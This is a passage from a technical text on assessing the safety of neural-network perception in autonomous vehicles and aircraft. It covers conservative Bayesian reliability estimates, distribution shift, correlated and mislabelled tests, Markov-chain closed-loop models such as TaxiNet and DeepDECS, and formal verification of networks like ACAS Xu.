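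Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the rate is below a limit p, and the car has driven n miles without a fatality. The least favourable prior then puts all its probability on two rates. It gives θ to ε itself, since a car that only just meets its goal gets the least credit for a clean record. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above p, since a car that barely violates the limit is the hardest to expose by driving. The assessor's confidence in the claim is

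θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the worked case, p is the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is one hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 10% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million.

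The same formula applies to the emergency brake. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 encounters and the goal is 1 in 100,000, a 90% prior belief reduces the required number of encounters from 30,000 to about 8,300, while a 10% belief raises it to about 57,000.

The 69 million miles only reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%, which makes the saving less impressive than it looks. Most of the confidence comes from the evidence behind the initial 90%, so a reviewer should examine that evidence at least as closely as the driving record. No matter how far the car drives, these two beliefs cannot support a claim that its rate is below ε.

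The least favourable prior depends on the question. The prior that minimises confidence in a limit differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst cases for the probability that the software will run without failure for a given number of future demands.

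The result also depends on how much detail the log contains. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. It can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose it makes one error after a long clean record. If the log doesn't record which kind of error it was, a finite number of further successes restores confidence. If the log records a false alarm, confidence can drop to zero permanently. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allowed for a good monitor that never raises false alarms. In the worst case, no good monitor ever raises one, so a single false alarm rules out every good monitor.

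The assessor can avoid this by showing that even good monitors make both kinds of error at some minimum rate. Even then, after about 900 billion correct decisions and one error, the monitor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the log leaves out the type of error. A team that records both missed pedestrians and ghost braking only as "failure" could therefore think its analysis is cautious when it is far too optimistic.

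### When the roads change

Every estimate so far assumes that the profile is known and stays the same. The team can check this by comparing the shares of day, dusk and fog in the field with those it assumed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For the two towns in the first table, this measure is only 4%, but the failure rate doubles. A shift of the same size between two regions with equal failure rates would have no effect, so the team should also recalculate the weighted failure rate.

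In the paper's example, a robot works in four situations with success rates between 86% and 98%. When the share of each situation changes, the robot's overall success rate falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, though its success rate in each situation stays the same. In field data, this pattern typically indicates a changed profile. If the failure rate within a region rises instead, the region probably contains something new, such as snow. Growth in the paper's "unassessed" category, which holds cases that fit no region, is another warning.

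Measuring failure rates in the field requires labels, which are expensive, so some methods estimate a detector's performance from its own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that one common family of these methods tends to overestimate performance when conditions change, so a team relying on them could miss a decline. The paper proposes a correction that compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data.

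### Tests that share a cause

Suppose the team collects its 30,000 encounters on 300 drives, with 100 encounters on each. If the weather and streets on a drive determine whether the network handles all the encounters on that drive or none of them, the team has only 300 independent tests. Observing no failures then supports a failure rate below about 1%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would support. Successive images of one pedestrian depend on one another even more strongly than encounters on the same drive.

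Dependence between failures shows up in field data as clusters. If encounters fail independently at a rate of 0.37%, a drive of 100 encounters should have two failures about one time in twenty. If failures regularly cluster on the same foggy evening, the team should count drives or evenings instead of encounters.

An assessor who suspects that test results depend on one another can include that doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference so that the assessor states how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less probable. In a similar model, Salako and Muhammad found that a record without failures first raises confidence but eventually lowers it. This is because a very long run without failures makes it more likely that a car has been driving in persistently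 easy conditions, which reveal little about how it performs in difficult ones.

### Who decides that the network failed

The oracle can be wrong too. If annotators overlook one missed pedestrian in five, the measured failure rate in the first town is 0.30% instead of 0.37%. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, 30,000 encounters with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate, instead of 1 in 10,000. An automatic oracle that uses the car's own sensors can also miss failures because a pedestrian missed by both the camera network and the radar never enters the log.

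Judging an intervention is harder than judging an omission. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad recommend using later recordings to judge cases where the system did not intervene, and reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention in cases where it did. The reconstruction depends on a simulation, and their model doesn't account for errors in the resulting labels. A team can estimate those errors by having two people independently judge the same sample of encounters. Frequent disagreement, or a reported collision that was logged as a success, shows that the labels are unreliable.

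### A new version of the network

Test results apply only to the version of the network that was tested. Salako and Muhammad consider their results valid only between significant software updates, among which they count further training and changes to the decision threshold. A sudden change in the failure rate on a release day is easy to see in field data if every log entry includes the version.

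The team can still use some of its earlier evidence. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor believes that the new one is at least as safe. If the assessor is certain of this, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher at 80% because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but is only 80% confident that the new one is at least as safe. The same figures apply when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

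Retraining is also a common response to changing conditions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes avoiding unnecessary updates by intervening only when the data have changed and performance has measurably declined, and by recalibrating the model's scores instead of retraining it after moderate changes. For a safety team, each avoided update also preserves the current version's driving record, although recalibrated scores can still change which pedestrians the brake responds to.

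## Checking the whole control loop with a probabilistic model

The safety of a system that uses a neural network depends on both the network's failure rate and what happens after an error. If a car's camera network misses a pedestrian in one picture but detects her in the next, the car brakes a tenth of a second late, which rarely matters. In an aircraft that steers by camera, one wrong reading can turn the plane away from the centre of the taxiway. The next picture then shows the taxiway from an angle that the network may handle worse, so one error can make another more likely.

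An analyst can study such sequences by modelling the network, the controller and the vehicle as one loop. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that the model satisfies a stated property, such as never hitting a pedestrian. This probability applies to the real car only if the model's assumptions hold.

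### Building the chain

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 18 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 12 m to stop and covers 1.4 m between pictures. The fusion step requires the camera's confirmation, and one detection is enough to start full braking. The analyst builds the model in four steps:

1. Reduce the physical situation to a finite set of states. Here these are the five distances at which the camera takes a picture while the car can still stop (18.0, 16.6, 15.2, 13.8 and 12.4 m), plus "braking in time" and "too late".
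2. Replace the camera and its network by a confusion matrix for each state, which gives the probability of each possible report. In this illustration the network misses the pedestrian 10% of the time at every distance.
3. Add the controller and the dynamics. A detection leads to "braking in time", and a miss leads to the next shorter distance.
4. Compute the probability of reaching "too late".

The car brakes too late only if the network misses the pedestrian five times, so the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Realistic models have many paths to an accident instead of one, and analysts use programs such as PRISM or Storm to add up their probabilities.

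### TaxiNet

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies these steps to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses each picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. The researchers divided the distance into five ranges (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) and the heading into three (left, straight and right). They added error states to the resulting 15 ordinary states.

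They checked whether the plane stays within 8 m of the centre line, which keeps it on the taxiway, and whether it turns more than 35° from the line. The PRISM query for the first property is P=? [F (cte = −1)], which computes the probability that the distance variable, cte, eventually takes the value −1, reserved for "off the taxiway".

The confusion matrices came from 11,108 pictures. This is the one for heading:

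| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network put 70% of the headings and 62% of the distances in the correct range. At that accuracy, a plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead gets a wrong steering command on its first move 39% of the time.

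Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results as curves, but they also print the model's code, and its first few moves are easy to calculate by hand. Within three moves, the plane has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and about a 1.7% chance of turning too far. These figures are far below 39% because the controller corrects most wrong turns on the next move, but they rise to roughly 8% and 10% after ten moves.

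The model also shows that wrongly steering right is more dangerous than wrongly steering left. If the first command wrongly sends the plane left, the next one turns it back 97% of the time. After a wrong command to the right, this falls to 76%, because the network recognizes right-hand headings so poorly. Almost all the departures within three moves therefore happen on the right-hand side. Overall accuracy alone would not show a developer the need to collect more pictures of planes heading right.

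These probabilities are not estimates for a real aircraft. The model reduces the plane's dynamics to a simple set of jumps between ranges, and nobody has shown that these cover everything the plane could do. It also treats errors in distance and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they also assume the distribution of pictures stays fixed and the test pictures are independent samples from it. These assumptions again require a correct operational profile, but now separately in every state.

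### A guard on the network's inputs

The researchers added a run-time guard that checks each picture before the controller uses the network's output. They had used a separate set of 5,554 pictures to look for patterns in the network's internal activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If a new picture produces one of these patterns, the system rejects the picture and takes another. After rejecting ten pictures in a row, it aborts.

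The guard passed 82.1% of the pictures. Accuracy on those was only slightly better, at 66% for distance and 76% for heading. But by the same hand calculation, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls by about half, from 0.9% to 0.4%, and so does that of turning too far, from 1.7% to 0.8%. An accident usually takes several errors in a row, so a small improvement in each reading reduces the probability of an accident by a larger proportion.

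Păsăreanu and colleagues also report that the system very rarely aborts. This is the least convincing result, because the model gives every new picture the same 82.1% chance of passing, whatever happened to the last one, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 30 million. But if glare caused the first failure, the second picture will probably contain the same glare. If each failure led to another 80% of the time, the system would abort on 2.4% of readings.

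### How certain are the probabilities?

A confusion matrix is estimated from a limited number of pictures, so the researchers used a tool called FACT to turn the counts behind the matrix entries into a confidence interval for the final probability. The guarded system had both lower risk and narrower intervals.

PRISM checked the guarded model with a horizon of 30 in less than a tenth of a second, but FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4, or three moves, within two hours. Even reaching 4 required deleting every transition that never occurred in the data.

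Some of the missing transitions are dangerous. In 2,101 pictures, TaxiNet never mistook a plane heading left for one heading right, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (at 95% confidence). On the centre line, such an error would make the controller turn the plane further left, past its limit. In the one case where the researchers could compare results with and without the missing transitions, the difference was very small. They suggest proving that such errors cannot occur. A separate study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), left the network out of the model and derived which sequences of its outputs would keep the plane safe. It used measured error rates only afterwards, to estimate how often the network would violate that condition.

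### DeepDECS: designing the controller around the errors

The TaxiNet study took the controller as given, but *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of model to choose one. Its method, DeepDECS, starts with a Markov model of the system with perfect perception, automatically adds the network's errors, and then searches for the controllers that best meet the requirements.

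DeepDECS runs one or more checks on each input and keeps a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. The controller can then use doubtful inputs instead of discarding them, but act more cautiously on them than on trustworthy ones. The researchers used two checks. One passes an input if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%, and the other if a proof shows that no small change to the input would alter the network's answer.

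The main case is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The probability of a collision-free journey must be at least 90%, and the robot should lose as little time as possible.

The confidence check passed 28,843 of 49,000 test inputs. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right for 95% of the inputs that passed and for only 50% of those that failed. The model assumes that another agent is nearby in 80% of cases and on a collision course in a quarter of those. Combining the counts with the second figure shows what each report is worth:

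| Network's report | Confidence check | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| collision | passed | 82% |
| collision | failed | 46% |
| clear | failed | 10% |
| clear | passed | 2% |

Without the check, the controller could not tell the last two rows apart, and a "clear" report would carry a 4% risk. Suppose the robot goes ahead only if nobody is nearby or a "clear" report passes the check, and looks again after each wait. It would then avoid a collision 98.8% of the time and wait an average of 0.8 times per waypoint. To be equally safe without the check, it would also have to wait after about five in six "clear" reports, for an average of 2.5 waits per waypoint. Both averages assume that each new look is independent of the last.

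Calinescu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared whole sets of controllers. Perfect perception gave the best trade-offs between safety and time, followed by the network with both checks, then the network without any check. When they designed controllers as if the network were always right, the predicted safety and travel time usually differed from the actual values. They also applied DeepDECS to a system that keeps drivers attentive in partly automated cars, where the controller must balance risk against annoying the driver.

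In DeepDECS, adding a check provably never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it, but the proof assumes that the confusion matrices are exact. In practice, each added check doubles the number of matrices and leaves fewer test inputs for each, so a controller may respond to noise. Even with only the confidence check, there are just 180 test examples of the most dangerous error, in which a "clear" report passes the check although the robot is on a collision course. DeepDECS uses point estimates without confidence intervals, so the paper's "correct-by-construction" claim applies only to the model.

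The paper's formula is better to use for repeating the calculation than its worked example. The formula divides each count by the number of inputs with the same true class, but the example divides by the number with the same check result, so the example's probabilities add up to two instead of one.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, because the confusion matrices no longer describe the network's errors. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes a version of DeepDECS that adapts during operation. This version measures the errors of the updated network and uses the results to search for a new controller.

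### Five misses in a row

The chain for the emergency brake uses the 10% miss rate five times, as if each picture showed a different pedestrian. Suppose instead that the network, once it has missed her, misses her again in the next picture with a probability of 80%. The probability of five misses is then

0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.041, or about 4%.

The car brakes too late about 4,000 times as often as the first model predicts, yet the confusion matrix is the same in both cases. If the network misses 80% of the pedestrians it missed one picture earlier and 2.2% of those it detected, the overall miss rate is still 10%, because 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2.2% ≈ 10%. A team that measures only the confusion matrix therefore cannot tell which case applies.

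A longer approach to a pedestrian gives the network more opportunities to fail. If a tracker drops her after five consecutive misses, the probability of losing her at least once in 50 pictures is 0.04% when misses are independent and about 36% when they are persistent.

The TaxiNet model has the same weakness. Its most common route off the taxiway is a wrong turn to the right followed by two failures to correct it. These have probabilities of 27%, 20% and 17%, which multiply to the 0.9% found above. If a shared cause made the second failure follow the first 80% of the time, the plane would leave the taxiway by this route in about 4% of runs.

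The team can test the assumption with recordings if it keeps the pictures in order. If misses are independent, a set of 10,000 separate five-picture sequences has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one complete miss. With 80% persistence, the set should contain about 400. Checking SMIRK's requirement for five-picture sequences produces this kind of data.

### Adding memory

The most direct remedy is to add the last report to the state. For the emergency brake, the state would be the distance and whether the network missed the pedestrian in the previous picture. The chain then uses a miss probability of 80% after a miss and 2.2% after a detection, which gives the correct 4%.

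If the TaxiNet model included the previous reading of distance and heading, its 15 ordinary states would become 225, with fewer pictures for each. Only 398 of the 11,108 pictures show a plane far to the left. Dividing those among the five possible previous distance readings leaves an average of about 80 for each, before separating them by heading. The pictures must also come from continuous recordings, while a shuffled test set is enough for an ordinary confusion matrix.

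A chain that uses only the previous picture may underestimate long runs of misses. Suppose the network never detects 5% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses the others in 5.3% of pictures independently. The overall miss rate is again 10%, and a miss follows a miss 53% of the time. The chain predicts five misses in a row in 0.8% of encounters and twenty in a row in about 1 in 2 million, but the true figure is 5% in both cases.

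In this case the model needs a variable for the cause, which keeps its value throughout the encounter. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for environmental conditions, with TaxiNet as its first example. It builds a separate perception model for each condition, so a plane that starts in poor light can have the error rates for poor light on every move. This removes the dependence that comes from the listed conditions, but any dependence that comes from clothing remains unless the analyst lists clothing as a condition.

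### Intervals in place of single probabilities

Another approach treats the error rates as uncertain and calculates the worst case. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition has a range of probabilities, and the model checker finds the values within the ranges that make an accident most likely. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds such a model from confidence intervals. Each state pairs the vehicle's true situation with the estimated one.

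In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on an emergency brake. They divided the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. A team with ten bins needs 99.5% confidence in each interval to be 95% sure that all ten are right.

They then widened the intervals because the detection rate also changes within a bin. Their artificial test detector, for example, finds 62% of obstacles at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. If 10,000 pictures from that bin give an average of 50%, the confidence interval extends only about one percentage point either way and excludes the true rates at both distances. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to all the data, measured how much it changed across the bin (here 24 points), and added that amount to each side of the interval. The widened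 interval runs from about 25% to 75%, which contains the true rates but is about twice as wide as necessary. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer pictures, so their confidence intervals are wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues ran a realistic test with a YOLO network in the CARLA driving simulator. The car approached a parked Toyota at 72 km/h from 50 m away and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The controller had no memory and did not brake when the network failed to detect the obstacle. The STPA constraint on continued braking would remove this weakness. The model's range contained the measured safety probability for every bin width, while the results of a model with single probabilities instead of intervals never did. This is good evidence against point estimates, although a very wide range would also contain the measured value, and Cleaveland and colleagues concede that their bounds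 are quite conservative for wide bins.

The proof holds only if the detection rate varies no more within each bin than the fitted curve does. The confidence intervals are also calculated as if all 181,000 pictures were independent, but the pictures came from only 500 drives, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

More importantly, an interval around the average does not cover persistent misses. For the network with 80% persistence, plenty of data would give a narrow interval around 10%, and the model would still put the probability of five misses in a row close to 1 in 100,000. For a model without memory to cover the true behaviour, its interval would have to run from 2.2% to 80%. The worst case would then be 0.8⁵, or 33%, eight times the true figure of 4%. With an interval this wide, a team can be safe without modelling the dependence between misses, but it may have to reject a brake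 that is good enough.

### Restricting what the controller may do

Some recent methods add a shield, which is software that blocks actions that could lead to danger. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception step outputs a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, and the shield uses that set to determine which actions to allow. When an image is unclear, the set can be larger and the system more cautious. This approach makes the model much larger, because it combines every true state with every possible set of estimates. TaxiNet's 15 ordinary states would give 15 × 2¹⁵, or 491,520 combinations.

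*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) combines a shield with intervals for the network's error rates. The system is guaranteed to stay safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where β is the probability that the shield selects a suitable action and γ is the probability that the system stays in the safe region after such an action. The guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true error rates.

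Such a bound falls quickly as the number of steps increases. If βγ is 0.999, the guarantee is 95% for a five-second approach at ten pictures a second, but 55% for a minute of driving. The car may be much safer, since the formula gives only a lower limit. For an emergency brake, the team should therefore apply the formula to single encounters and combine the result with the field data on how often encounters occur.

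### When a Petri net is easier

Markov chains become awkward when many things happen at once. Suppose a model covers ten parts of the brake's electronics, each of which can be working, failed or restarting. A chain that lists every combination has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states. A Petri net describes the same system with 30 places, one for each condition of each part, and tokens that move between places when a part's condition changes. It can also show directly that two processes are waiting for the same data connection, or that one restart can begin only after another has finished. Calinescu and colleagues mention both Petri nets and Markov models as common ways to describe controllers.

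A Petri net is more compact to write than a Markov chain, but it may not reduce the calculation, because programs usually convert it back into a Markov chain with all its states to obtain exact probabilities. It is a good choice for modelling message delays, restarts and repairs around the camera network. It offers no advantage for the network's own errors, because the team would still have to measure how one missed picture affects the next.

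## Proving bounds on the network and on the closed loop

The error rates in a probabilistic model come from test pictures, so its result may not hold for pictures unlike them. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has recorded. Thirty thousand failure-free encounters support the claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000, whereas a proof that a network answers correctly throughout a region of inputs rules out any failure there, however often each input occurs. To get such a proof, the team has to define both the region and the correct answer mathematically. Delseny and colleagues list specifying a learned component and verifying it as separate challenges. Specification is usually the harder of the two for a camera network.

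### Intervals and what they lose

A network property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. A common example is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a small amount δ. Programs called verifiers look for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but whose output violates the second. A verifier proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

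Most proofs concern networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, takes the lowest and highest value of each input and uses them to compute lower and upper bounds on the output of each layer in turn.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is the difference between the two units, so it is always 0. Interval propagation gives each unit the range 0 to 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. These bounds are loose because the method doesn't track that both units have the same input, so it allows for the impossible case where one is 0 and the other is 1.

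The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. It proves that the output never exceeds 2, but it can't prove that the output never exceeds 0.5, although that is also true. An over-approximation can establish safety, but if it overlaps the unsafe region, the team doesn't know whether the network can produce an unsafe output or the approximation is too loose.

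Better methods keep a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. For x between 0 and 1, both units equal x, and x − x is exactly 0. If x can also be negative, down to −1, the ReLU function bends at 0, so no single straight line describes it. The verifier can enclose each unit between two lines, such as x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. Subtracting these bounds shows that the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, half the width of the interval result. The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0. Both units equal 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, so the difference is 0 everywhere.

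Verifiers that split in this way can be complete, meaning they always reach an answer given enough time. But they can take too long, because each ReLU unit has two cases, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware lacked the memory. Developers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

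*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined an early prototype of these networks. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out wrong advice in untested cases. The paper's verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It temporarily allows ReLU units to have inconsistent values and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs, and often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

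| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved |
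| The advice is consistent in a specific region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out |

The 41 proofs in the first row took an average of 2.7 hours each. The 35 refutations in the second row found behaviour that turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The refutation in the last row revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

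Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the network's advice avoid collisions, and left that question to later work. Each property they checked concerns a single moment, but the aircraft receives new advice repeatedly, and every turn changes the network's next input. A network could therefore give defensible advice at each moment and still steer the aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues also note that their program uses rounded arithmetic, so even its single-moment results are not strictly proofs.

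### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven ranked tools, led by α,β-CROWN. It uses straight-line bounds like those above, adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible, and splits the cases that remain. It won again in 2026 against twelve others, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the regular part of the competition, it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions. These are some of its results:

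| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | the ten properties from 2017 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | at least one box still marks the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
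| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | same class if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | same class after pixel changes of several sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools have become much better at verifying ACAS Xu, and three of them answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. For other networks, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGG-16 but only 62% of those about transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU units are. A larger allowed change also makes a question harder, because it leaves more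 units undecided. The percentages don't represent performance on typical pictures. For the transformers, the organisers of that test had removed questions that a basic method could already answer and most of those with an easily found counterexample.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, gets 83.5% of unaltered pictures right, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and robust for 66.0%. A network of the same type trained for changes of 8/255 gets 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%. By comparison, the ordinarily trained network in Dong and colleagues' reliability study got 91.5% right. Such a loss of accuracy would be hard to justify in a pedestrian detector, even with the proofs.

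### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers can have bugs too, and several entrants in the 2026 competition gave wrong answers. The organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They penalised 955 from Agate, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no penalised answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

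A lack of penalties is only weak evidence that a tool's proofs are correct, however, because the organisers normally notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It may have a better method for transformers, but ten of its answers on other tests incurred penalties, and the transformer test contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake. Other tests do have known answers, including one made by turning logic puzzles with known solutions into networks and another with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

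The word "verified" also covers different kinds of evidence. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. NNV, another entrant, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A safety team should therefore ask which method produced a result and, for an important property, repeat the analysis with an unrelated tool. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce a written proof that a separate program can check.

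### From single decisions to a control loop

For a vehicle that a network controls, the team wants to know all the states that it can enter, called its reachable set. Reachability analysis computes an over-approximation of this set step by step:

1. Choose the starting states, such as all cars within 1 m of the centre of the lane.
2. Compute bounds on the commands that the network could give in those states.
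3. Use the vehicle's dynamics to compute every state that could follow.
4. Repeat from the new set, and check at each step whether it contains an unsafe state.

Errors in the computed bounds can grow quickly. Suppose cars start within 1 m of the centre of the lane, and a steering network moves each car halfway back to the centre at every step. All cars are then within 0.5 m of the centre after one step and within about 1 mm after ten. In interval arithmetic, the offset lies between −1 and 1 m and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so the next offset lies between −1.5 and 1.5 m. The interval widens because the calculation combines a car on the left with the correction meant for a car on the right. Each step starts from the larger interval, and after ten steps it extends 58 m to either side, so the analysis cannot show that the car stays on the road.

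The cause and remedy are the same as for the two ReLU units. If the verifier keeps the relation between offset and correction, it correctly computes x − x/2 = x/2. For a real network, the verifier can only approximate this relation, so each step adds a small error to those from earlier steps. A controller that draws nearby states together shrinks the earlier errors, while unstable dynamics magnify them.

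The team can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but dividing each of five state variables into ten parts gives 100,000 pieces. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) joins the parts of the loop into one network (composition) and repeats it for several time steps (unrolling), so that a verifier can keep relations from one step to the next. Unrolling ten steps makes the network roughly ten times as deep.

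In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) applied closed-loop analysis to the question that the Reluplex study left open. Their method works backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. It also rounds the aircraft's state to a grid, so that they can run the network on each of a finite number of inputs. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight.

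The analysis assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. These favourable assumptions strengthen the finding that the system is unsafe, although they would have weakened a proof of safety. A real intruder may also fly straight, and worse sensors would not remove a collision that occurs with perfect ones. The finding applies to the early prototype of ACAS Xu and not to every later version. Still, the prototype's networks were unsafe in the closed loop even though researchers had proved many sensible properties of them.

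### Replacing the camera with a generator

Unlike ACAS Xu, which receives a few numbers, the emergency brake receives camera images. To compute the next reachable set, the verifier must account for every image the camera could take from a given position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) notes that there is no established way to describe this range of images mathematically.

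*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce plausible pictures. The model's inputs are the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers that vary the scene. Connecting its output to the controller produces one larger network that goes from state to command, and existing tools for state-based controllers can analyse it. The paper uses this approach to verify the closed-loop behaviour of a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the same task as TaxiNet's.

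The proof assumes that the generator can produce every picture that matters, which is a strong assumption for the taxiing system. *Scalable Surrogate Verification* describes how the original study reduced colour pictures of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. The researchers then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, which was hard to analyse. Two extra numbers represent everything about the scene except the aircraft's position and heading. A version of this system in the 2026 competition limits both numbers to the range from −0.8 to 0.8. The proof therefore covers an imitation of the generator, over part of its range, and the pictures it produces are very small. They may be detailed enough to show a taxiway, but a distant pedestrian would not be visible.

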